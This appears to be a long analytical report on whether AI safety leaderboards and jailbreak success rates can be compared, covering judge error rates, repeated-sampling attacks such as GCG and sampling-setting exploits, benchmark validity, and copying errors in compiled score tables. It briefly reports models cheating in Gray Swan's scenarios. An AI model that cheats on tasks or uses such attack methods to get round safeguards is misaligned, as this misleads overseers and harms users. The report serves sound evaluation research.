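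OpenAI's models did better than Google's on both trackers. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated rankings would put one pair in the same order half the time. A full match across four shared models would be much stronger evidence, because unrelated rankings would match only one time in 24.

The size of the gap is harder to compare, because the two operators measure different things. Gray Swan's figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If that chance is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

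1 − (1 − p)^k

For chemical misuse, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 19% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 59% against Gemini 4 Neon. The true figures could be higher, because real attackers learn from their failures and Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most requests in a domain. If many different attacks occasionally worked on a model but none worked reliably, the model would do poorly in Gray Swan's tests even though FAR.AI would count no attacks against it.

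FAR.AI's own data allow a more direct check on the choice of attacks. For Grok and Gemini, Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of model and domain by how often the random attacks succeeded, and again by how often the hand-specified ones did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order, so the weak spots were much the same with either set of attacks. Both sets used the same requests and the same judge, so this check cannot reveal a fault in the requests or the judge.

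### What outsiders can check

Keeping test items private helps keep developers from training on them, deliberately or by accident, but it also prevents readers from checking the test. Batzner and colleagues could find the line-break fault only because HELM publishes its prompts and answers. If Gray Swan's harness had a similar fault, an outsider would see only an unusual score. The company publishes its data by model and by environment, and its site has a changelog and a page for reporting errors. These help with faults that show up in the totals.

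FAR.AI compromises differently, by leaving details that could help attackers out of the public version of its report and letting governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers request the full version. It also showed the report to frontier companies before publication so they could correct factual errors. Specialists can therefore examine the method, but buyers and journalists have to trust that some of them did. Four of the five evaluations in Artificial Analysis's Safety Index are public, and the company developed the fifth itself.

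The harmful requests also need checking. Outside experts reviewed the technical half of FAR.AI's set and partly disagreed about how feasible and harmful the chemistry and explosives requests were, since some of the information has legitimate uses. FAR.AI answers that, without a jailbreak, every model it tested recognised nearly all of these requests as harmful and refused them. That supports counting the answers as failures of the safeguards, but it doesn't establish that they would help anyone build a weapon, and Timm and colleagues did not test whether the information was accurate.

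MLCommons is unusually open about such limits, as its warnings about its own AILuminate grades show. It has also released an early version (0.5) of a jailbreak benchmark, which compares a system's safety with and without attacks. MLCommons has described the benchmark's weaknesses but has not yet named the systems it tested, so buyers can't see how a particular product did. For version 1.0, it plans lower error rates in its automatic evaluator, more languages and public leaderboards that identify the systems.

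### Who pays the operators

Rerunning everything costs money, and the developers who gain most from a good rank are also natural customers for a testing company. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" and promotes the company's own safety methods to the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several open-weight models did badly on the tracker, and a poor public score could create demand for what the company sells.

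Gray Swan replies that it pays for the public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and keeps editorial control of the results. It is developing 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, yet it published the 94.3% break rate for Nvidia's model, the worst on its prompt-injection test, which is some evidence in its favour. But one harsh result for a partner cannot rule out subtler influence, such as over which hazards to test or when to publish. Zico Kolter, a co-founder, told TechCrunch that he hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. If that happens, developers will value a place on the list more, and the conflict-of-interest policy will matter more.

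In its launch statement, FAR.AI calls itself an independent nonprofit and names no funders. It has no obvious commercial interest in how the models rank, but it promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards and suggests governments could require it when they buy AI systems. The leaderboard is the main evidence that such a standard is needed.

### The tested endpoint and the deployed product

FAR.AI tested every model through its developer's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. It sent each attack as a single message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and gave the models no tools. Developers usually add filters to this interface, so the results reflect those filters as well as the model's own training. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes the leaderboard as an evaluation of the safeguards that developers "actually ship".

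That is a fair description for a company that builds on the API. But the same model can be part of a system that differs from the one tested. A chat app may have a different system prompt and different filters, and the developer may close the account of a user who keeps asking about weapons. An agent with access to files and a web browser can cause harm in ways that a chat test doesn't cover.

The difference is greatest for open-weight models. A company that runs one on its own computers gets no filters unless it adds them, which is why Kolter wants buyers to know how well such a model behaves by default. A ranking that puts an open-weight model without filters below a closed model with several may be accurate for both as tested, but it would be a poor guide for a company that plans to add good filters of its own.

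A developer can also change its filters without renaming the model. FAR.AI ran its tests in the weeks beginning 29 June and 13 July 2026, and promises to update the leaderboard as new models appear. By early December, Gray Swan's tracker listed newer models from all four developers, and a buyer choosing among those would need new tests.

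## The case that most safety scores cannot be compared or read as risk

Sceptics doubt that new tests would settle the buyer's question, even if one operator ran them all under one protocol. They argue that attack success rates often estimate different quantities, or estimate the same quantity badly, so a lower rate need not mean a safer model. They also argue that even a well-measured score, such as the share of a fixed list of requests that a model refuses, does not estimate how much harm the model will do in use.

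The first argument comes from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft. A year earlier, Chouldechova et al. (2024), in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, had argued that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The 2025 paper replaces that general warning with conditions for a sound comparison. Its examples of failure come from well-known studies, and it doesn't count how many published comparisons fail. Nobody else has counted them either, so "most" is the sceptics' judgement.

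### The quantity behind an attack success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues start from a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. For each treatment, the trial estimates the survival rate among all patients who might receive it. This rate is called the estimand. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment, a larger trial would not have fixed the comparison, because the two percentages would still estimate different quantities.

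For an attack success rate, a threat model defines the estimand. It specifies which answers count as harmful, which population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker knows and can do. For one plain attempt per request, the estimand is

α = Pr[s(L(P), P) = 1], with P drawn from D

Here D is the population of harmful requests, P is one request from D, L(P) is the model's answer, and s equals 1 if the answer meets the criterion for harm.

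Two rates can be validly compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities they are meant to estimate make sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its intended quantity accurately, which requires suitable requests and a judge that applies the stated criterion.

### How the number of attempts changes the rate

Testers differ on when a request counts as a success for the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues examine Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how a model picks its words. Its inventors reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an older attack that adds a string of characters to the request.

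For GCG, they refined the string over 500 steps and took a single answer per request. For their own attack, they took 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge assessed that one. In effect, the attack succeeded if any of the 392 answers was harmful.

Suppose a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is

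1 − (1 − 0.01)^392 = 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same 1% chance, which is reasonable when a tester repeats a request in fresh conversations and the model picks its words at random.

A benchmark average of 1% can also include requests with very different chances of success. If a tenth of the requests had a 10% chance per attempt and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%, but about 10% of requests would succeed within 392 attempts, compared with 98% if every request had a 1% chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own chance of success and uses a small number of attempts to estimate how those chances are distributed.

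To show the effect of that spread, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each setting. With one attempt, the success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. With 49 attempts, it rose with the temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and small chances add up over 49 attempts.

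They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 jailbreaks. On this model, the best one had a success rate of 88% with about 50 attempts, while plain requests sent once had a rate of 31%. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Even so, much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage probably came from repeated attempts.

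Some researchers count success in the opposite way. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if every attempt succeeds, because it measures how reliable an attack is. Under that rule, the rate falls as attempts increase. For a request with a 50% chance on each of five independent attempts, the three rules give very different results:

| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeds | 50% |
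| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 97% |
| All five attempts succeed | 3% |

The press figures for Gray Swan's prompt-injection test may not be comparable either. The 94.3% for Nvidia's model covers 15 attacks, while the 2.3% and 2.5% for the two Gemini 4 models may be for a single attack. If so, the Gemini rates correspond to 29% and 32% within 15 independent attacks. The Gemini models would still be much harder to break, but by a factor of about 3 instead of nearly 40.

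### Requests that are not harmful

Two tests that count attempts the same way can still mislead if their requests don't represent the harm they are meant to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories, that were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Models complied with 80% to 94% of the plain requests in some categories, including adult content. But a model could answer at least two of the adult-content requests, one for tips on using adult dating apps and one about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work, without violating any reasonable reading of the policies.

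Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, as evidence that the models broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Many of the requests ask whether a model can do something, such as write campaign scripts, without giving it enough detail to do so.

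Other readers might classify the seven borderline requests differently. But if experts can't agree that an answer breaks the rule, a high score for such answers is weak evidence of danger. Using the same ten requests for every model would not fix this, and it would favour models that refuse anything to do with politics.

### Judges that err differently on different models

Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that a judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If α is the true success rate for single attempts, the reported rate will on average be

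reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When the judge catches the same share of harmful answers (TPR) and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones (FPR) for models A and B, the reported gap between them is (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B), where α is a model's true rate of harmful answers. As long as TPR is higher than FPR, the reported gap is smaller than the true gap, but the models rank in the same order. With the overall error rates that FAR.AI published for its judge, a true gap of 20 points would be reported as about 15.

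The ranking of models is no longer reliable if the judge's error rates differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, but the reported success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. Those figures arise if the judge catches 76% of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for B. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so the group asks testers to report both error rates for each model.

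Real judges make such mistakes. One team found that two kinds of judge often labelled Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that dedicated classifiers and general-purpose AI judges erred in opposite directions.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 69% of the time. If one flagged answer counts as a successful attack, a model that never gave a harmful answer would then look easy to break. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), correcting for false alarms moved one repeated-sampling attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. The paper recommends collecting several positive verdicts per request instead of stopping at the first.

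### Whether a score measures one property

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Many readers assume a refusal score measures a single property, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for that property in HELM Safety's results for 81 models.

Three of the four relevant sets of requests hardly distinguished the models, because average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%. Stewart and colleagues analysed the HarmBench results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each item's difficulty and each model's ability, and uses them to predict which items a model will pass. If a single tendency to refuse produced the scores, a single ability estimate for each model should have predicted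 them well.

A statistical model with three abilities predicted results much better than the best one with a single ability. On results kept out of the fitting, its prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.258, compared with 0.322. The three abilities covered direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Copyright items made up 100 of the 398 items in the analysis, so an AI model can lose a quarter of its marks by reproducing protected text. The HarmBench score therefore partly measures how a model handles copyright, even if someone reads it as a measure of whether the model helps with weapons.

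The result applies to this group of models, many of which are successive versions from the same developers. Stewart and colleagues also required a perfect score from both AI judges for a pass, and a more lenient pass mark might change the size of the difference.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models in similar orders. For benchmarks labelled as testing refusal, safety detection or bias, the correlations between rankings were often near or below zero. According to the paper, this does not prove that the benchmarks are badly designed, because such a label may cover several distinct properties.

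Khan and Hadfield-Menell looked for the same kind of agreement within individual harms. If benchmarks measure privacy harms well, a model should rank similarly on privacy across benchmarks, and those ranks should be closer to each other than its ranks for different harms within one benchmark. Only four of ten categories met this standard. Rankings agreed more on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content than on privacy, political campaigning and hate. A buyer worried about fraud can therefore put more trust in a ranking from an unfamiliar benchmark than a buyer worried about privacy can.

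### From a score to a risk

Safety engineers define risk by how likely a failure is and how severe its consequences would be. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks against that definition. They use "safety" broadly, to include bias and privacy.

| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Covers only known, well-understood risks | 170 (81%) |
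| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail results | 166 (79%) |
| Uses single exchanges without wider context | 143 (68%) |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 (34%) |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Gives a principled basis for those levels | 14 (7%) |

Of the 210 benchmarks, 198 (94%) acknowledge some source of uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues say that benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval, though they don't count how many do. For AI benchmarks in general, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

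Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and call their counts indicative. They stopped adding benchmarks when new ones revealed no new patterns, so the percentages may not hold for all safety benchmarks. A pass-or-fail test of a known risk can be what a buyer needs. The review's criticism applies when someone presents the pass rate as the probability of harm.

To show how far apart the two can be, Yu and colleagues combined refusal rates from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, with WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. They estimated how often each harm would occur in use with the formula

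estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates were similar for two of the categories:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |

The refusal rates differ by about four points, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold. Both frequencies are for the same model, each for a different harm, so they don't show that one model is ten times as dangerous as another. The frequencies also leave out severity, and one useful answer to a terrorist could do more damage than a thousand explicit stories.

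The calculation assumes that a model fails on real queries as often as on the benchmark's requests. This may be wrong because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, testers rarely make requests equally difficult across categories, so one category may get much harder requests than another. WildChat's users also differ from those of some other products. The estimate shows that exposure matters, but it isn't accurate enough to predict how many harmful answers a company's customers will see.

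In a second example, Yu and colleagues compared how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. After adjusting for severity and the quality of the answers, they put the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, largely because they estimated that ChatGPT reached 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. That difference mostly reflects popularity, so it should matter to a health official planning for a whole country but not to a parent choosing a chatbot for one child.

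The estimates become even less certain when they include the severity of harm. Yu and colleagues also estimated what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench, probably the most precise number in the calculation, by rough figures for the number of relevant queries, the chance of a lawsuit and the damages, and got about $10,000 a year. For damages they used $31,591, the centre of past awards on a logarithmic scale. But an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can raise far above that figure. If the awards followed a lognormal distribution with the spread the paper gives, the average would be about 13 times larger.

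### Comparing models without measuring risk

Supporters of single-protocol trackers can answer that a buyer often needs to know only which of two models is safer. The buyer can learn that one model resists attacks better without knowing how many real attacks will occur. The sceptics' framework allows for this, because Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparisons only when the measurements are mismatched or invalid. They also accept that red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can prove that a weakness exists even if no success rate is calculated.

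This answer works well when the gap is large. Gray Swan reported cheating in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. If both had really cheated in 10% of runs, the judge would have had to miss at least 92% of Astra's cheating and wrongly flag at least 45% of Grok's honest runs. Such large errors in opposite directions are unlikely, so the order of these two models on Gray Swan's scenarios is believable even without the judge's exact error rates.

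Random mistakes by the judge also have a limited effect. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety across countries, ran 1,000 simulations that changed labels at random, at rates based on how often its judge had disagreed with other labels. The rankings stayed much the same, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The simulations cannot rule out a systematic bias for or against particular models, which is the error that worries Chouldechova and colleagues.

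The answer is weaker for models with similar scores. It fails if one developer trained its model on the test items, because the questions then no longer measure the same thing in every model.

A fair comparison of two models under one set of conditions can rank them wrongly for another. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests always work on model A and the rest never do, while every request has a 1% chance of working on model B each time it is tried. With one attempt per request, the success rate is 10% on A and 1% on B, so B looks ten times safer. After 11 independent attempts per request, B's rate is higher than A's, and after 392 it is 98%, while A's is still 10%. A company that bans users after a few suspicious requests might reasonably prefer B, but one that releases a model for anyone to download should worry about attackers who can keep retrying.

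Yu and colleagues point out that weighting by real-world use leaves the order of models unchanged. This is true within one category, where the same factor multiplies every model's failure rate, but the order may change for an overall score. For example, Claude 3 Opus refused 84% of all AIR 2024 requests and Llama 3 8B refused 71%, but Llama refused more of the requests for sexual content (80% against 69%), the most common of the four harms in the WildChat estimate.

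A buyer also cannot decide from a relative comparison whether to use any of the models. If the best model on a list gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts, a company may accept that for an internal search tool and reject it for a public chatbot with millions of users. To decide, the company needs estimates of how many people will try to get dangerous help, how often they will succeed and how bad the results would be. Few safety benchmarks provide more than an estimate of the success rate.

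## How often copied numbers are wrong, and whether it changes conclusions

A buyer who reads a refusal rate in a compiled table relies on whoever copied it from the original report. Medical researchers have studied this kind of copying for about 20 years and find mistakes in most reviews, but the mistakes seldom change a conclusion. Language models now copy digits from a table almost perfectly, but they differ in which rows they select, and software still attaches scores to the wrong benchmark names. The error rate for tables of AI safety scores is unknown.

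### Checking medical reviews against their sources

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 10,386 trial entries from 829 meta-analyses in 201 systematic reviews of the harms of medical treatments. Each entry gives the number of patients in each of two groups and how many in each group suffered the harm. The team compared these numbers with the trial's publications and public registry record, and could not reproduce 1,762 entries (17.0%). At least one such entry appeared in 67% of the meta-analyses and 85% of the reviews.

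The 17% figure overstates how often reviewers miscopied numbers. In 747 of the 1,762 entries, the reviewers had used numbers that appear in none of the sources, or had assumed that nobody was harmed because the trial didn't mention the harm. Some of those numbers may be right. About 9% of all entries (900) had a demonstrably wrong number or had the right numbers in the wrong group.

Xu and colleagues then recalculated 288 of the affected meta-analyses, leaving out those where nobody could establish the true numbers. The estimated effect changed by a fifth or more in 13% of the 288. In 6.6% the result gained or lost statistical significance, and in 3.5% it changed direction, for example from an apparent increase in risk to an apparent decrease. All 288 contained errors, so the share of all meta-analyses with a changed conclusion would be smaller.

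Smaller checks also found many mistakes. Gøtzsche and colleagues picked two trials at random from each of 27 meta-analyses, and in 17 of the meta-analyses (63%) they found an error in at least one of the two. Ford and colleagues redid 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found 80 extraction errors, 22 eligible trials that the reviewers had missed and 35 trials that should have been excluded. Statistical significance reversed in 4 of the 16, a much higher share than in Xu's sample, but some of those reversals came from choosing the wrong trials. One review of lung cancer screening had 151 errors, and *Errors in systematic reviews* classifies 124 of them as misrepresentations of published reports.

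The most recent and most reassuring check is *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), in which experienced reviewers repeated 10 meta-analyses without seeing the original results. Eight of the 10 repeats differed from the original by more than 10% in the estimate or its precision. After the team had seen the originals and corrected its own mistakes, five still differed by that much, but none differed in direction or significance. With only 10 cases, the confidence interval for the rate of differences in direction or significance extends up to 28%. The sample was also unusually well documented, because only 10 of 300 candidate reviews met the entry criteria.

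Hamilton and colleagues blamed the original reviewers for three of the 27 discrepancies in extracted data (11%), and they call this consistent with Xu's 17%. But the 11% is a share of discrepancies, while Xu's 17% is a share of trials. Three errors in the 40 reports that both sides had extracted would be 7.5%, which is close to the 9% of entries that were clearly wrong in Xu's data.

### Copying errors in the research on copying errors

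Researchers who study copying errors also make them. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) covers a study in which Jones and colleagues checked reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its strict review methods. The paper's text reports errors in half of 42 reviews, but its table gives the number of reviews as 34. Xu and colleagues, describing the same study, report errors in 20 of 34 reviews, or 59%. Both papers report that the errors had little effect, and Mathes and colleagues quote Jones and colleagues as finding that none changed a review's conclusions.

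In a second, clearer case, Mathes and colleagues report that Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013) found extraction errors in 8% to 42% of the data, depending on the outcome and the review. The original paper, *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, gives a range of 8% to 17% for errors. The 42% is the highest share of numbers that differed because two reviews had chosen different, defensible figures from the same trial. Copying the range from the later paper makes the highest error rate look more than twice what it was.

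Carroll's paper also contradicts itself. Its table shows differences of choice in 25% of one review's data on repeat operations and 21% of another's, but its text swaps the two percentages. Mathes and colleagues give them as the text does. An exact copy of a source can therefore still be wrong. AI papers contain inconsistencies too. Reuel and colleagues give the size of their collection as 101,843 results in the abstract and 101,955 in the body.

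### Choosing among several correct numbers

Carroll's group compared three reviews of operations for broken hips. In one trial, three patients had a repeat operation and three more were waiting for one. Two of the reviews counted six and the third counted three. Another trial had an extra group of 111 patients whose surgeons could not or would not assign treatments at random. One review included that group and the others left it out. These differences came from choices the reviews didn't explain, not from typing errors.

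Such choices can cause more disagreement than mistakes do. Tendal and colleagues had experienced methodologists and PhD students extract data from the same 45 trials. Any two people reached similar results 53% of the time for single trials, and 31% of the time for the 10 meta-analyses built from them. The methodologists agreed more often than the students on single trials (61% against 46%). People had picked different time points, scales and comparison groups, and some had also made errors. Seven of Hamilton's 27 discrepancies arose because a review hadn't explained how it chose among a trial's results.

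Safety papers leave at least as much choice about which number to copy. A jailbreak paper may report a success rate for every combination of attack, model and judge, but a leaderboard usually has room for only one. Two careful people could copy different numbers from the same page, and a check for typing errors would not flag either.

### What each error looks like on a leaderboard

Most of the errors catalogued by medical researchers have a close counterpart in a table of AI scores. The medical examples below come from Xu and Carroll, except the one on spread.

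| Error | Medical example | Leaderboard counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong field | A review entered 482 patients with heart failure. The trial had 68, and 482 was the number who stopped treatment because of side effects. | Someone enters the refusal rate for harmless requests as the rate for harmful ones. |
| Swapped groups | A review entered groups of 53 and 55 patients as 55 and 53. | Two models in neighbouring columns exchange scores. |
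| Wrong time point | A review used deaths within six months as deaths within a year. | An old version's score appears under the current version's name. |
| Wrong measure of spread | A review used a standard error as a standard deviation. | Someone reads a standard error as the half-width of a confidence interval. |
| Missing result entered as zero | A trial had no data on severe infections, and a review entered none in either group. | A missing attack success rate becomes 0%, the best possible score. |
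| Double counting | A review counted two publications of one trial as two trials. | One test run enters a database from a paper and again from a leaderboard. |
| Untraceable number | A review entered 9 and 17 cases of heart failure from a trial with 14 cardiac events in total. | A score has no link to a source. |

Wrong numbers, including those from the wrong field, made up 49% of the errors in Xu's study. Untraceable numbers made up 30%, zeros entered for missing results 12.5%, and swapped groups 2%. The zeros are a particular concern in safety tables, because an untested model with an attack success rate of zero would rank as the safest.

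The mistake about spread can have spectacular effects in medicine and sports science. A standard deviation describes how much individuals differ. The standard error of their average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so it is always smaller. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a meta-analysis of strength training that included a study in which the average squat rose from 123 to 148 kg. To put studies on a common scale, the analysts divided the gain by what they took to be the standard deviation and applied a small correction:

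(148 − 123) / 1.7 × 0.96 = 14.1

But 1.7 kg was the standard error. The standard deviation was 7.7 kg, which gives a result of 3.1. In *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, Sandercock (2024) cites a review that found statistical errors in 45% of meta-analyses. The most common error was mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation.

On a leaderboard, the same confusion would usually distort a score's error bar but not the score itself. Suppose a paper gives a refusal rate of 90% ± 3. If the 3 is a standard error, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way, but if it is the half-width of that interval, the interval extends only 3. A reader who mistakes a standard error for a half-width may treat a small lead over another model as firm when it isn't.

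These errors matter more when the numbers are small. Xu and colleagues describe a trial with 100 patients in which two people die in the treatment group and one in the comparison group. If a reviewer enters one death instead of two, the relative risk falls from 2 to 1 and the apparent danger disappears. The best safety scores are also close to zero. In Gray Swan's cheating test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, so one misplaced decimal point would erase the tenfold gap between them.

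### What a second reader achieves

Medical guidelines recommend double extraction, in which two people copy the data independently and then resolve any discrepancies. Tang, Wang and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 100 participants, who extracted data on side effects from trials of drugs and of other treatments (*Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*). Working alone, participants made at least one error in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others. After cross-checking, the rates fell to 45% and 40%.

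Cross-checking works best when at least one person is right. If two people each go wrong on 65% of trials, independently of each other, both will be wrong on 42% (0.65 × 0.65), which helps to explain why so many errors survived. With error rates of 5% each, both would be wrong on only 0.25%. A second reader should therefore help a great deal with clearly labelled scores and much less with a confusing table, where both readers may make the same mistake.

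Evidence from published reviews is weaker. In Xu's sample, 83% of the reviews stated that two people had extracted the data, yet most of those reviews must have contained errors. Reviews that reported double extraction or checking had slightly lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.9), but the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 2.5, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or with harm. Some teams may also not have strictly followed the procedure they reported.

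Mathes and colleagues describe a less laborious method, in which one person extracts the data and another verifies them. Buscemi and colleagues compared it with full double extraction on 30 trials. Double extraction produced significantly fewer errors but took 49 minutes longer on average, and neither method led to a significantly different result in any of six meta-analyses. In another study, beginners and experienced extractors both got about a quarter of the items wrong. For a leaderboard, it would make sense to have two people check the scores near the top and one person check the rest.

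### Extraction by language models

Published accuracy figures for language models in medicine mostly describe old models. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review from March 2026, reports that a single model is about 80% accurate overall at extracting data, with 80% to 90% accuracy for simple facts such as where a study took place and less for outcomes. When GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same data, the answers they agreed on were 94% accurate, and the rate of invented data fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. Agreement doesn't rule out errors, because two models can misread an ambiguous table in the same way.

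Newer models have almost certainly improved on this, but the tests make it hard to tell by how much. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* points out that most earlier evaluations used one model, a small dataset or a single run, and that in several of them the models assessed their own output.

The human answers that models are compared with are imperfect too. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic papers against data that two medical students had extracted and a surgical resident had checked. This kind of test marks a model wrong whenever it is right and the humans are not. For *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained people labelled whether articles shared their data. When experts audited those labels, they corrected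 about a third. Most of the disputes were about what counts as sharing data, so more careful reading would not have settled them.

### Leaderboards built automatically from papers

Machine-learning researchers began to automate this work in 2019. *MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) traces the field from a system that used an early language model to recent ones in which several models work together. AxCell, a well-known system published in 2020, extracted results from the tables in machine-learning papers. Its developers drew on Papers with Code, a website where volunteers maintained leaderboards and linked papers to their software. The original site closed in July 2025, but researchers still train and test extraction systems on datasets built from its entries, and those datasets may still contain the volunteers' mistakes.

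Extracting a usable result is harder than copying a number. In MetaLead, a hand-made dataset of 3,568 results from 43 papers, each record includes the task, training data, test data, metric and score. If a system gets each of these five fields right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A sixth field records whether the result belongs to the paper's own method, a variation of it or an older method included for comparison. Even people can find this hard to tell. Timmer and colleagues mention a paper whose text describes a method as a baseline while its results table labels the same method "Ours".

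The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from graph machine learning, which works with network data. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers. The software screens titles and abstracts, then identifies the datasets and relevant tables, and then extracts the results for one dataset at a time. Ritzert found that extracting everything in one step was less reliable.

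In a test, six language models extracted a table of 26 results from one paper. Three copied all 26 rows and three copied only 17. All 129 copied numbers were correct. The nine missing rows were variants of methods, which the models had probably mistaken for side experiments. Leaving them out would not have changed the top score, but for two methods the missing variant had scored higher than the version that all six models kept.

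The test covered one table, and the software worked from the paper's source text, where rows and columns are explicit. Numbers in a PDF or a chart are harder to read. Ritzert also warns that the leaderboard may combine results from different test procedures or metrics. The leaderboard has safeguards, such as a search for outliers, but even experts can struggle to decide whether two results are compatible.

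Some compiled safety tables show signs of copying without much editing. Wizwand is a website that lists the best reported result for each of many benchmarks. Its safety page had 16 rows, and four named no method. In two others, for AIR-Bench and AttaQ, the best method was "REINFORCE++ (Ours)". The word "Ours" makes sense only in the paper that introduced the method, so someone or some program presumably copied the label from a results table. The scores, 0.66 and 0.81, may well be correct, but readers can't tell from the label whose method it was, which model it was applied to or whether anyone checked the row.

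Accurate copies can also go out of date. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found faults in how the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's software measured agents. The maintainers responded quickly and disclosed the faults on web pages, but correcting the code doesn't change scores they have already published, and copies of the numbers still circulate without the warnings. None of the faults changed which generation of models was stronger, but they affected finer comparisons.

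### Attaching scores to the right names

The software behind Evaluation Cards matches name variants such as "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" by first looking for the exact name in a list of known aliases. If that fails, it ignores capital letters and punctuation, then strips a few known endings. A name that still has no match stays in the database as written and goes to a person for review.

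Reuel and colleagues took random samples of about 200 names of each kind and checked the matches by hand:

| Kind of name | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Models | 98.3% |
| Metrics | 86.7% |
| Benchmarks | 77.4% |

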